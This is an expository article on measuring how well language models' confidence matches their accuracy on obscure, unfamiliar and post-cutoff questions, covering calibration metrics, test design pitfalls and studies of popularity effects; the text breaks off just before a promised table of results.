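# Calibration of Language Models on Rare, New and Post-Cutoff Questions

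## What calibration is and which questions count as unfamiliar

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster assigns to claims match how often those claims turn out to be true. If a weather service is calibrated, rain falls on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right, and the same match holds at other levels of confidence.

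Calibration matters because nobody can check every answer, and readers can use a well-calibrated model's confidence to decide which ones to check. Much of the evidence on calibration comes from trivia and exam questions about subjects that have been written about extensively. Those results may not hold for questions about a minor medieval bishop, a company founded last month or an election that hasn't happened yet. A model will get fewer of these questions right, but that is a calibration failure only if its confidence doesn't fall to match.

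### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low confidence is overall. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

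Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. The first gives every answer 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three errors. The second gives its seven right answers 95% confidence and its three wrong answers 85%. Its confidence separates all the right answers from the wrong ones, but it is poorly calibrated, because every answer it gave 85% confidence is wrong.

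Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, an early study of image and document classifiers, wrote perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

A finite test cannot verify this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers share the same one. The usual remedy is to sort answers into groups of similar confidence. Let group k hold nₖ of the N answers, with average confidence cₖ and a share aₖ of right answers. The expected calibration error is then

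ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

An ECE of 0.20 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. The result depends on how the tester chooses the groups, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warned that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. A larger drawback is that ECE does not measure discrimination, so the model that always gives 70% confidence gets a perfect ECE of 0.

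The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, compares each probability pᵢ with its own outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The score is also "proper", which means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their honest best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*).

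If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, and the score is the average, 0.25. Giving every answer 50% confidence also scores 0.25, since each answer then adds 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. Giving every answer 70%, the actual accuracy, adds 0.09 for each right answer and 0.49 for each wrong one, for a better score of 0.21.

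The reason for the tie shows up when the score is split into parts. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits a first split to Sanders in 1963; the three-part version that most people use now comes from Murphy in 1973. Write a for the overall share of right answers, and let all answers in a group have the same confidence. Then

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

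- calibration term = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a · (1 − a)

The calibration term uses the same gaps as ECE, but squares them. It is traditionally called "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad. The resolution term improves the score when the model sorts its answers into groups that differ in how often they are right. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, so changing the model's confidence can't reduce it.

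| Confidence in ten answers, seven of them right | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 50% for all | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 95% for the right ones, 85% for the wrong ones | 0.29 | 1 | 0.219 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.219 |

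Confidence of 90% and confidence of 50% receive the same penalty, because one is 20 points too high and the other is 20 points too low. The last row scores slightly worse than a flat 70% despite perfect discrimination. A tester who saw only the two Brier scores would prefer the flat 70% model, even though its confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) therefore treats the Brier score as a measure of overall quality, not of calibration alone. Resolution is also not quite the same as AUROC. If the model in the last row had given its 95% to the wrong answers and its 85% to the right ones, resolution would still be 0.21, because squaring removes the direction, but AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

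The uncertainty term of the Brier score depends on what the outcome y records. When a model forecasts events, the term depends on the share of events that happened, so it is the same for every forecaster on the same questions. When a model answers questions, y records whether its own answer was right, so this "irreducible" term changes with the model's accuracy, from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to about 0.05 at 95%. Brier scores from an easy test and a hard one therefore can't be compared directly.

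The tester and the model must also attach the probability to the same thing. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 prediction-market questions to five models and asked each for a yes or no and for its confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50%, so it seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead. Nel scored the figures as probabilities of yes and reported an ECE of 0.395, the worst of the five. If they are read as confidence in the model's own answers, it averaged about 80% confidence and got 65% right, so it was still overconfident, but by about 15 points on average rather than 40.

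### Four ways to obtain confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output layer gives a probability to every token that could come next. The token probability of an answer combines the probabilities of its tokens, for instance by a geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. It measures how probable a particular wording was at that point in the text. This is close to confidence in the answer when the whole answer is one token, as with lettered multiple choice. It is less close with open questions, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of a single answer between them, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

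Token probability also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it, across five open models and four question sets. Replacing a bare question with the prompt that had originally produced the answer raised the average token score from 0.149 to 0.732 and AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The confidence the same models stated in words had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so the choice of prompt decided which method looked better on average. Changing how ECE was estimated made little difference by comparison.

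Verbalized confidence is the confidence figure a model gives when a prompt asks for one. It is the usual choice for commercial systems because it needs no access to the output layer. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens rather than a numerical readout, and that developers do not explicitly train models to produce it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In Nel's test, however, Claude Opus 4.5 spread its figures over the whole range from 0 to 100%.

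A tester can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues group the answers by meaning and take the largest group's share as the confidence. This measures how stable the answers are, but a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it in every sample. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

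The remaining method is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this P(True). It measures the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being true, which can differ from how likely the model was to produce that answer. Kadavath and colleagues found the method reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them. One difficulty they noted is that models tend to find their own samples plausible.

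The same label can refer to different measures in different papers, so comparing two studies requires checking what each one computed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses "self-consistency" to mean the average verbalized confidence within the majority answer, and calculates "token probability" from the digits of the confidence figure rather than the words of the answer.

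Early findings on calibration need some care for the same reason. Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were more overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues found the opposite trend in language models of up to 52 billion parameters, whose calibration on lettered multiple-choice questions improved with size, though replacing an option with "none of the above" made it worse. Nakkiran and colleagues later found good calibration on open questions too, measured by agreement among samples, but it was reliable only in base models (trained only to predict text) that answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning, or having the model reason step by step before answering, broke this calibration.

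### Kinds of unfamiliar question

Four kinds of question count as unfamiliar here. They differ in whether the missing information exists somewhere.

Many facts appear only rarely in the training data, and these make up the "long tail". The birthplace of a provincial judge, for example, might occur in two or three documents, and a model may retain it, garble it or lose it. The answer exists, and a person can usually find it with a search engine or an archive.

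Other questions concern entities absent from the model's training data, such as a drug that got its name after training ended or a village newspaper that was never included. Here too the answer exists, but only outside the model, and retrieval (searching for documents and supplying them before the model answers) can provide it. If somebody made the name up, however, there is nothing to look up, and the right response is to point that out.

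Facts can also change after the training cutoff, the latest date from which the training data contain substantial information. If a ministry gets a new head after the cutoff, the new name is easy to look up, but the model may have learned the old one from thousands of sentences. Nothing in those sentences marks them as outdated, so signals that work for obscure facts, such as disagreement among the model's sampled answers, may not reveal the error.

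Events that are still undecided are different, because no document contains the outcome. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the event itself. A perfect system would assign 100% to the solution of every mathematical problem, but no system could do that for the winner of every election, where 60% may be the best possible forecast. Most forecasts involve both kinds of uncertainty, because a model can also lack available information, such as last week's news.

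Some test questions fall between these cases. Researchers often ask a model to "forecast" events that happened after its training cutoff but before the test. The tester can score the forecast immediately because the outcome is on record, but a model with search access could look it up. A finished but unpublished experiment also has a result, but a search won't find it. Both are forecasts for the model, provided that the outcome does not leak.

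### Why familiar questions can flatter a model

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer. If it got 90% of well-known facts right and 40% of obscure ones, its ECE would be 0 on the first set and 0.50 on the second. It would look calibrated on the well-known facts only because its fixed confidence happened to match its accuracy there. That confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either set.

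*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If a model has accuracy a and attaches the same confidence q to every answer, its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). For an overconfident model, both improve as accuracy rises, even if q stays the same. The effect also appeared in practice, with a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE across 40 averages for pairs of models on particular datasets. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared models only on questions that both had answered correctly or both had answered wrongly. On these questions, the model with the better raw calibration scores often lost its lead.

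*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that an uncorrected model had an ECE of 17.6 points on questions like those in its training set and 30.5 points on other kinds, with confidence measured by the paper's version of self-consistency. This rise matters to anyone relying on the model's confidence. But ECE alone does not show whether confidence fell too little or did not fall at all. To tell, a tester needs to compare accuracy with average confidence on each set of questions, and also needs AUROC.

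Nel points out that a model can look calibrated on older questions because it has memorized the facts along with suitable confidence, so its results on them reveal little about how it handles real uncertainty. An average over a mixed test can also hide errors in opposite directions. If a model gives 80% confidence to two equally large groups of answers, and 95% of the familiar ones and 65% of the obscure ones are right, it looks perfectly calibrated overall.

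Kadavath and colleagues observed this difference between calibration and discrimination when they trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training only on trivia, the model's predictions still helped to separate the mathematics, coding and story-completion questions it could answer from those it could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

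## How to test whether calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions

To test whether calibration carries over, a tester gives a model familiar and unfamiliar questions and compares its confidence with its accuracy on each set. It is hard to make the sets differ only in familiarity, and differences in format, difficulty, sample size or grading can also produce a gap in measured calibration.

### Setting up the comparison

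Developers rarely publish their training data, so testers need a proxy for how often an entity appears in it. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) used backlinks, the number of other Wikipedia pages that link to the entity's page. For recent events, testers can use the date relative to the training cutoff.

Testers should choose a measure of familiarity, and the cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar questions, before they see any answers. If they try link counts, page views and publication dates afterwards, they may well find one split that shows a calibration gap by chance. They also can't use the model's own accuracy or confidence as the measure, because that would sort questions by the result under study.

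The rare and familiar sets need questions of the same form. Chen and colleagues generated theirs from YAGO, a database of facts, using one template for each type of fact, such as "Who founded the business Microsoft?" They collected about 10,000 facts each on birth dates, founders and composers. Each of these questions has few correct answers, so the database probably lists them all. Both sets should also have the same mix of fact types. If the rare set held mostly founders and the familiar set mostly birth dates, the type of fact could explain a gap in calibration between them.

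The tester must also measure confidence the same way for both sets, with the same prompt and sampling settings. On Chen and colleagues' birth-date questions, Mistral-7B's Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.50 with verbalized confidence and 0.11 with agreement among repeated answers. A tester who used one method for well-known people and the other for obscure ones would mostly measure the difference between the methods.

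The results for each set should include accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC, with an interval around each. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence gives a signed gap, which is positive when the model is overconfident. ECE does not show the direction of the error, and AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that, in one case, a method calibrated on one question set improved the ranking of answers on another but had negative overall utility there.

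### What a pooled score hides

Imagine a model that answers 900 familiar questions with 87% accuracy and 100 rare ones with 45% accuracy, and gives 85% confidence every time.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points | Gap if all confidence drops to 82.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar | 87% | 85% | −2 | −4.2 |
| 100 rare | 45% | 85% | +40 | +37.8 |
| All 1,000 | 82.8% | 85% | +2.2 | 0 |

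The model's confidence on the rare questions is 40 points too high, but the pooled ECE is only about 0.02 because those questions make up a tenth of the test and slight underconfidence on the rest cancels part of their effect. Lowering all confidence to 82.8% would bring the pooled ECE to zero but barely reduce the overconfidence on the rare questions.

Grouping loss is the error left inside a group of answers with the same confidence when some kinds of answer in it are right more often than others. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns some people a 60% risk of cancer. Sixty percent of them do have cancer, but that could be everyone in one half of the group and 20% of the other half. For the Brier score,

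Brier score = calibration term + grouping loss + irreducible loss

grouping loss = average of (C − Q)²

Here C is the share of right answers among all answers with the same confidence, and Q is the true probability that a particular answer is right. Grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to the "uncertainty minus resolution" of the three-part formula in the previous section. In the example above, the calibration term contributes 0.0005 to the Brier score of 0.143, while the difference between familiar and rare questions contributes 0.016, more than thirty times as much.

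Nobody knows Q for a single answer, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They divide each confidence group into regions of similar inputs and compare how often the model is right in each region. Chance differences between small regions and differences in confidence within a group both inflate the estimate, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract a correction for each. They also choose the regions on one half of the data and measure the differences on the other half.

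This method gave no evidence of grouping loss when a language model labelled questions from five topics it had seen in training, but it did on five new topics. Image classifiers similarly had little or no grouping loss on ordinary test photographs and a substantial amount on paintings, toys and tattoos. Recalibrating on the pooled data did not remove the grouping loss.

Chen and colleagues then looked for grouping loss in models that write their own answers. For 5,000 birth dates, Mistral-7B's pooled confidence stayed close to its accuracy, but calibration was worse for less popular people and very poor for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. They estimated the grouping loss at only about 0.002. An average over all answers can stay that small even when confidence is badly wrong for one group, so testers should also report the gap between confidence and accuracy for each group.

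### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

Unfamiliar questions are usually harder, and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions of any kind. In the 1970s, psychologists described this "hard-easy effect" in people, who are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. One explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it drops less than accuracy does.

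*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found the same pattern in language models, whose confidence changed with difficulty even less than people's did. All 12 models in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had a larger signed gap on hard tasks than on standard ones. The GPT model's gap rose from 11 to 37 points, and the Claude model went from 2.5 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident.

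*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and got 79% right. GPT-4o was 86% confident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test but got 36% right. On reading questions from a college admission test, it was 79% confident but got 93% right. These two sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the study included a new test, LifeEval, in which the kind of question stays the same.

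LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability that a guess falls within that range. Scoring the stated confidence against this probability was a disclosed departure from the preregistered plan to mark each guess right or wrong.

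For the one-year range, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they averaged 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. A model needs the same knowledge of lifespans in both cases, so difficulty alone produced the gap of about 25 points on the one-year range.

Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than others. For each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a line showing how overconfidence grows with difficulty, defined as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes. The slope averaged 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996.

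Memorized life tables might explain part of that difference. An automated judge found strong signs of specific table values in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only answers without such signs. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, still had a slope of just 0.18 on its 692 remaining answers.

A 40-point gap on rare questions therefore doesn't show that rarity caused the gap. The tester also needs familiar questions that are equally hard. If the model in the example gets 45% of those right and still gives 85% confidence, it is overconfident on hard questions in general. If its confidence on them is only 60%, difficulty accounts for about 15 points of the gap on rare questions, and the other 25 are associated with unfamiliarity.

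To match the questions, a tester can sort both sets into difficulty bands and compare the signed gaps within each band. Difficulty should be measured independently of the answers under test, because picking familiar questions that the model got wrong would collect unlucky guesses along with hard questions. The model's confidence is not a good measure either, because, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out, a model can be confident on a problem that is hard for most other models. The share of other models that answer a question correctly would be a better measure. The tester can also compute AUROC only from pairs of questions with equal difficulty, so that a model doesn't score higher merely by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

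Matching works only where the sets overlap, so the tester should include hard familiar questions and easy rare ones. For instance, the country of an obscure village can be easy to guess from the village's name. The unmatched gap is still worth reporting because it is the error users will meet in practice. Matching helps explain where that error comes from.

### Small samples and empty bins

ECE is biased upwards in small samples. It adds up the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy and ignores their direction, so chance errors cannot cancel between bins (groups of answers). If a model gives 70% confidence and each answer really has a 70% chance of being right, the gap in a bin of ten answers will still average 11 points. In a bin of 100 answers, it will average under 4 points.

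*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model and found that the usual calculation gave large errors in samples of 200. In another simulation, with confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, fewer than 500 answers could reliably reveal a calibration error only if it exceeded 10 points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers.

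This bias matters most when the unfamiliar set is smaller than the familiar one. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from a single test and got an average ECE of 0.263 with 50 questions and 0.240 with 500. A rare set of 50 could therefore show an ECE about 0.02 higher than a familiar set of 500 even if the model were equally calibrated on both. ECE also varied more across the smaller subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.038 for subsets of 50 and 0.008 for subsets of 500.

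The simplest remedy is to use sets of equal size. If that isn't possible, the tester can repeatedly draw random samples from the larger set, each as big as the smaller set, and measure how much ECE changes. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) did this with images of light and dark skin, and most calibration measures changed significantly when only the size of the light-skin set changed.

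Debiased versions of ECE subtract an estimate of the chance error. They are useful even when the sets are the same size, because the overestimate can differ between models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes. The signed gap needs no bins and does not have this bias, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in it.

Equal-width bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, are also a problem because models use few distinct confidence values. In Michael and colleagues' LifeEval results, 91% of the chat models' confidence figures were multiples of 5%. Many bins may therefore be empty or hold only two or three answers, and an empty bin adds nothing to ECE, even if the model would be badly calibrated at that confidence level. Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE estimates were less biased when bins held equal numbers of answers, though no binning rule can separate answers with the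 same confidence.

A low average error can also hide one very badly calibrated bin. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models across patient groups, found that the error in the worst bin averaged 0.34, about five times the average ECE. But the worst bin often contains few examples, so its error needs to be reported with the number of examples in it.

Confidence intervals show which differences a test can support. If a model answers 45 of 100 rare questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from about 36% to 55%. If its confidence is 85% on every question, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be between 30 and 49 points, so 100 questions are enough to establish a failure that large. Smaller differences require far more questions. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models on 1,000 questions and got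 ECE intervals about 0.05 wide, too wide to distinguish 0.097 from 0.103.

Many testers compute confidence intervals by bootstrap, which means randomly resampling the questions many times and recalculating the score. These intervals can be too narrow when there are few questions. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 69% of the time with 15 items and 88% with 50, on right-or-wrong data. Wilson intervals stayed close to 95%.

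### Abstentions and grading errors

A model may decline more often on one set of questions than on the other, and how those abstentions are scored can change the result. Suppose it declines 40 of 100 rare questions and answers the other 60 with 85% confidence, getting 36 right. Leaving out the abstentions gives a gap of 25 points between confidence and accuracy. Counting them as wrong answers with zero confidence gives a gap of 15 points.

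The effect can be much larger. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that answered from retrieved documents. One policy, which assigned zero confidence to certain abstentions, had an ECE of 0.14 in two conditions and 0.95 in two others. Declining was the correct response in one of the conditions with an ECE of 0.95, so an abstention there could count as correct despite having zero confidence.

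Models also abstain for reasons other than missing knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' test, Mixtral refused the birth-date questions on privacy grounds. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 hedged responses such as "maybe" because their plan had no rule for scoring them, and kept only questions with a usable response from every model. A tester can avoid much of the problem by setting the scoring rule in advance and adding a second run in which the model must always give its best guess.

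Grading errors can create a gap in the same way. Obscure people and places often have several names or spellings, and the reference list may contain only one. If a grader rejects a tenth of the right answers on rare questions, a true accuracy of 45% is measured as 40.5%, which adds 4.5 points of apparent overconfidence. A grader that accepts wrong answers hides overconfidence instead.

Chen and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether an answer followed from the reference fact, and accepted any of the listed composers when a song had more than one. They checked 50 random judgments by hand and found no errors. That result is still compatible with an error rate of almost 6%, and a random sample that small is weak evidence about the rarest entities. Hand checks should cover each set separately, and the checker should not see the model's confidence.

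### What a report must contain

- The measure of familiarity, the dividing line, and evidence that the tester fixed both before the test.
- The number and source of the questions in each set, the exact prompt, and the method of obtaining confidence.
- Accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC for each set, with intervals, the binning rule and the number of answers in each bin.
- The signed gaps for familiar and unfamiliar questions of similar difficulty, and how the tester measured difficulty.
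- The number of abstentions in each set, and the results with and without them.
- The grader's error rate in each set, from a sample checked by hand.

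## Rare entities and thinly documented facts

Language models answer fewer questions correctly about obscure people, places and works than about famous ones. Their confidence is usually lower too, but by much less, so they are more overconfident about obscure subjects. Confidence also depends on which wrong answer a model gives. If a film has an obscure director, for example, a model may name a better-known one with high confidence.

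### How to measure rarity

The most direct measure of an entity's rarity is the number of training documents that mention it, but testers can only count these if the developer has released the data. Counting by name also gives too high a number when several people share the name. Even an accurate count doesn't show how rare a particular fact about the entity is. A famous singer may appear in millions of documents, but the name of her primary school in only one.

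Wikipedia page views are easier to get. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, used monthly views from 2015 to 2024. But views measure what people look up, and someone who was in the news for a week may have many views and little written about them. To check the measure, Abdallah and colleagues compared it with the probability that each of 22 open models gave to an entity's name on its own. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views suit some models much better than others. They also note that a model may know an entity with few views from specialist or non-English text. Anything without a Wikipedia page gets a popularity of zero, whether it is obscure or invented.

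Chen and colleagues measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages that link to it. This number depends partly on how editors organize the encyclopedia, since a village can collect dozens of links from lists of villages. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) used "sitelinks", which reflect how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the entity. This measure depends less on English, but it counts a one-sentence article as much as a long one.

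Ni and colleagues also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both a question's subject and its answer. This count is closer to the frequency of the fact itself, but it can't distinguish a film's director from its producer, because both names appear in the same articles. When two subject-answer pairs had the same count, models were more accurate on the pair whose count was larger relative to its subject's popularity.

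In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) treat low frequency as necessary for a fact to count as long-tail knowledge, but not sufficient to describe the problem. They also classify rare facts by language, region, specialist field and time. A tester who measures popularity only by page views may put a Chinese official and an American one in the same band even though a model's training data contains far more about the American.

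### Confidence falls less than accuracy

Early work measured accuracy, which alone doesn't show whether models are also less confident about rare entities. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues released PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and found that models recalled facts about popular entities more accurately. Abdallah and colleagues credit PopQA with making page views a standard measure of popularity.

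In the birth-date test described in the previous section, Chen and colleagues found that Mistral-7B was less well calibrated on less popular people, and that nationality made a larger difference than popularity. They published these results as curves, without a number for each group. They also didn't compare nationalities at equal link counts, so some of the nationality gap could come from differences in popularity.

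They then combined the questions about birth dates, company founders and composers and divided them into eight groups by link count. Across all groups, about 20% of Mistral-7B's answers were right when its confidence, measured by agreement among repeated answers, was about 50%. At the same confidence, accuracy tended to be above average for groups with more links and below average for groups with few.

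Ni and colleagues provide figures for accuracy and confidence. They asked six models about the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all now old. Confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

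| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 52.9% | 86.9% | +34 |
| Song performers | 31.5% | 83.5% | +52 |
| Players' birthplaces | 12.9% | 75.7% | +63 |

Accuracy was 40 points lower on questions about basketball players than on questions about films, and confidence was 11 points lower. The change in confidence varied a lot by model. Llama-3-8B's confidence fell from 90% to 60%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 75% to 79% as its accuracy dropped from 21% to 4%.

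Ni and colleagues chose the three sets because the popularity of the subjects decreases from films to players, but rarity explains only part of the differences in the table. The median song and the median player had similar numbers of sitelinks (10 and 9 among questions GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly, 7 each among the rest). The large drop in accuracy from songs to players must therefore have mostly another cause, probably that a player's birthplace is harder to recall than a song's performer.

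Comparisons within a set avoid this problem. Ni and colleagues calculated partial rank correlations, which measure how closely two quantities rise and fall together after removing the influence of others. For films, the subject's popularity had a correlation of about 0.3 with accuracy in the four Qwen models, but only about 0.1 with confidence. The two calculations control for slightly different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, popularity correlated positively with confidence in all 15 combinations of model and question set that Ni and colleagues analysed, so the models were less confident about rarer subjects, though only slightly. They left three of the Qwen models out of this analysis for basketball players because those models got so few answers right.

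The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Web Alignment Gap Analysis* is the one report of models whose self-assessment follows rarity closely. It reports that the best models' claims about how well they know a species match the species' presence on the web, while weaker models tend to be overconfident about obscure species or unsure about well-documented ones. The page gives no figures, and it compares the models' claims with web presence, not with the accuracy of their answers. A model could correctly claim little knowledge of an obscure species and still attach 90% confidence to a wrong answer about it.

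### When the wrong answer is popular

Ni and colleagues examined the wrong answers models give when they have to answer a question, such as who directed a film, without knowing the answer. For basketball players' birthplaces, between 69% and 79% of the five open models' wrong answers were cities with more sitelinks than the true birthplace. GPT-3.5 Turbo often named the same few cities, with only about 13 different answers for every 100 errors. The median wrong city had 186 sitelinks, and the median true one had 75.

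The pattern was much weaker for films and songs, where the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 44% to 64% of the open models' errors. A director picked at random from the same pool as the true directors would be more popular than the right answer about half the time. The directors GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly named were more obscure than the true ones, with a median of 5 sitelinks against 21.

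Ni and colleagues then looked only at confidence in wrong answers. For films and songs, models were more confident when the wrong answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject, with partial correlations from 0.14 to 0.66. Confidence also correlated positively with the wrong answer's popularity in most cases, at up to 0.31, but had almost no correlation with the subject's popularity, at 0.11 or less.

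For basketball players, confidence in a wrong city had little to do with the city's popularity or its association with the player. Ni and colleagues suggest that the wrong cities were nearly all popular and seldom appeared in articles about the players, which left little variation to measure. That may be right, but it means that the two parts of their explanation rest on different questions, since the clearest evidence that models favour popular answers comes from basketball, while the clearest link between popularity and confidence in errors comes from films and songs.

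Ni and colleagues measured confidence by average token probability, which may also have favoured popular names. Once a model has written the first part of a famous name, the rest is often nearly certain, and this raises the average even if the model was unsure whom to name. They describe their findings as correlations and do not claim that popularity causes overconfidence.

### A test built around popular wrong answers

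An experiment can get closer to the cause by keeping the question fixed and changing only the wrong options. Abdallah and colleagues did this with PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and a fixed rule then selected three of them according to their page views. The main versions were:

- Baseline, with three wrong options chosen at random.
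- Popular Trap, in which all three wrong options are more popular than the right one.
- Reverse Control, in which all three wrong options are less popular than the right one.

Abdallah and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model gave to the answer letter it chose. They report that average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option had low, medium or high popularity, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for low-popularity choices to 0.03 for high-popularity ones.

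The construction of the questions accounts for most of this large apparent failure of calibration. According to an appendix that breaks down nearly the same figures, they come from the Popular Trap version of MuSiQue, one of the four source datasets. Popularity is scaled within each question so that the most popular option scores 1, and "high" means above 0.7. In this version the most popular option is always wrong, and the right answer can score above 0.7 only if all three wrong options do too.

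Only about 4% of the right answers in MuSiQue score that high. A model that picked letters at random would therefore be right in at most about 4% of its high-popularity choices, which is close to the 3% observed. The appendix also shows that accuracy rose from 46% for low-popularity choices to 57% for medium ones, then fell to 3% for high ones.

Another headline result has the same problem. Abdallah and colleagues tested five models on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly without options. In the Popular Trap version, every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so the fact that 99.8% of errors went to a more popular option doesn't show that the models prefer popular options. The models got only 52% of these questions right, but there are no results for the same questions with less popular wrong options, so the drop could come from the multiple-choice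 format.

The better test is to compare the versions with each other. Across all 22 models and four datasets, average accuracy was 42.5% on the Baseline, 43.8% on the Popular Trap and 43.3% on the Reverse Control. Abdallah and colleagues explain that famous wrong options can be easier to rule out because they fit the question less well. Their results for two models on EntityQuestions, the largest of the datasets, show what happened to calibration:

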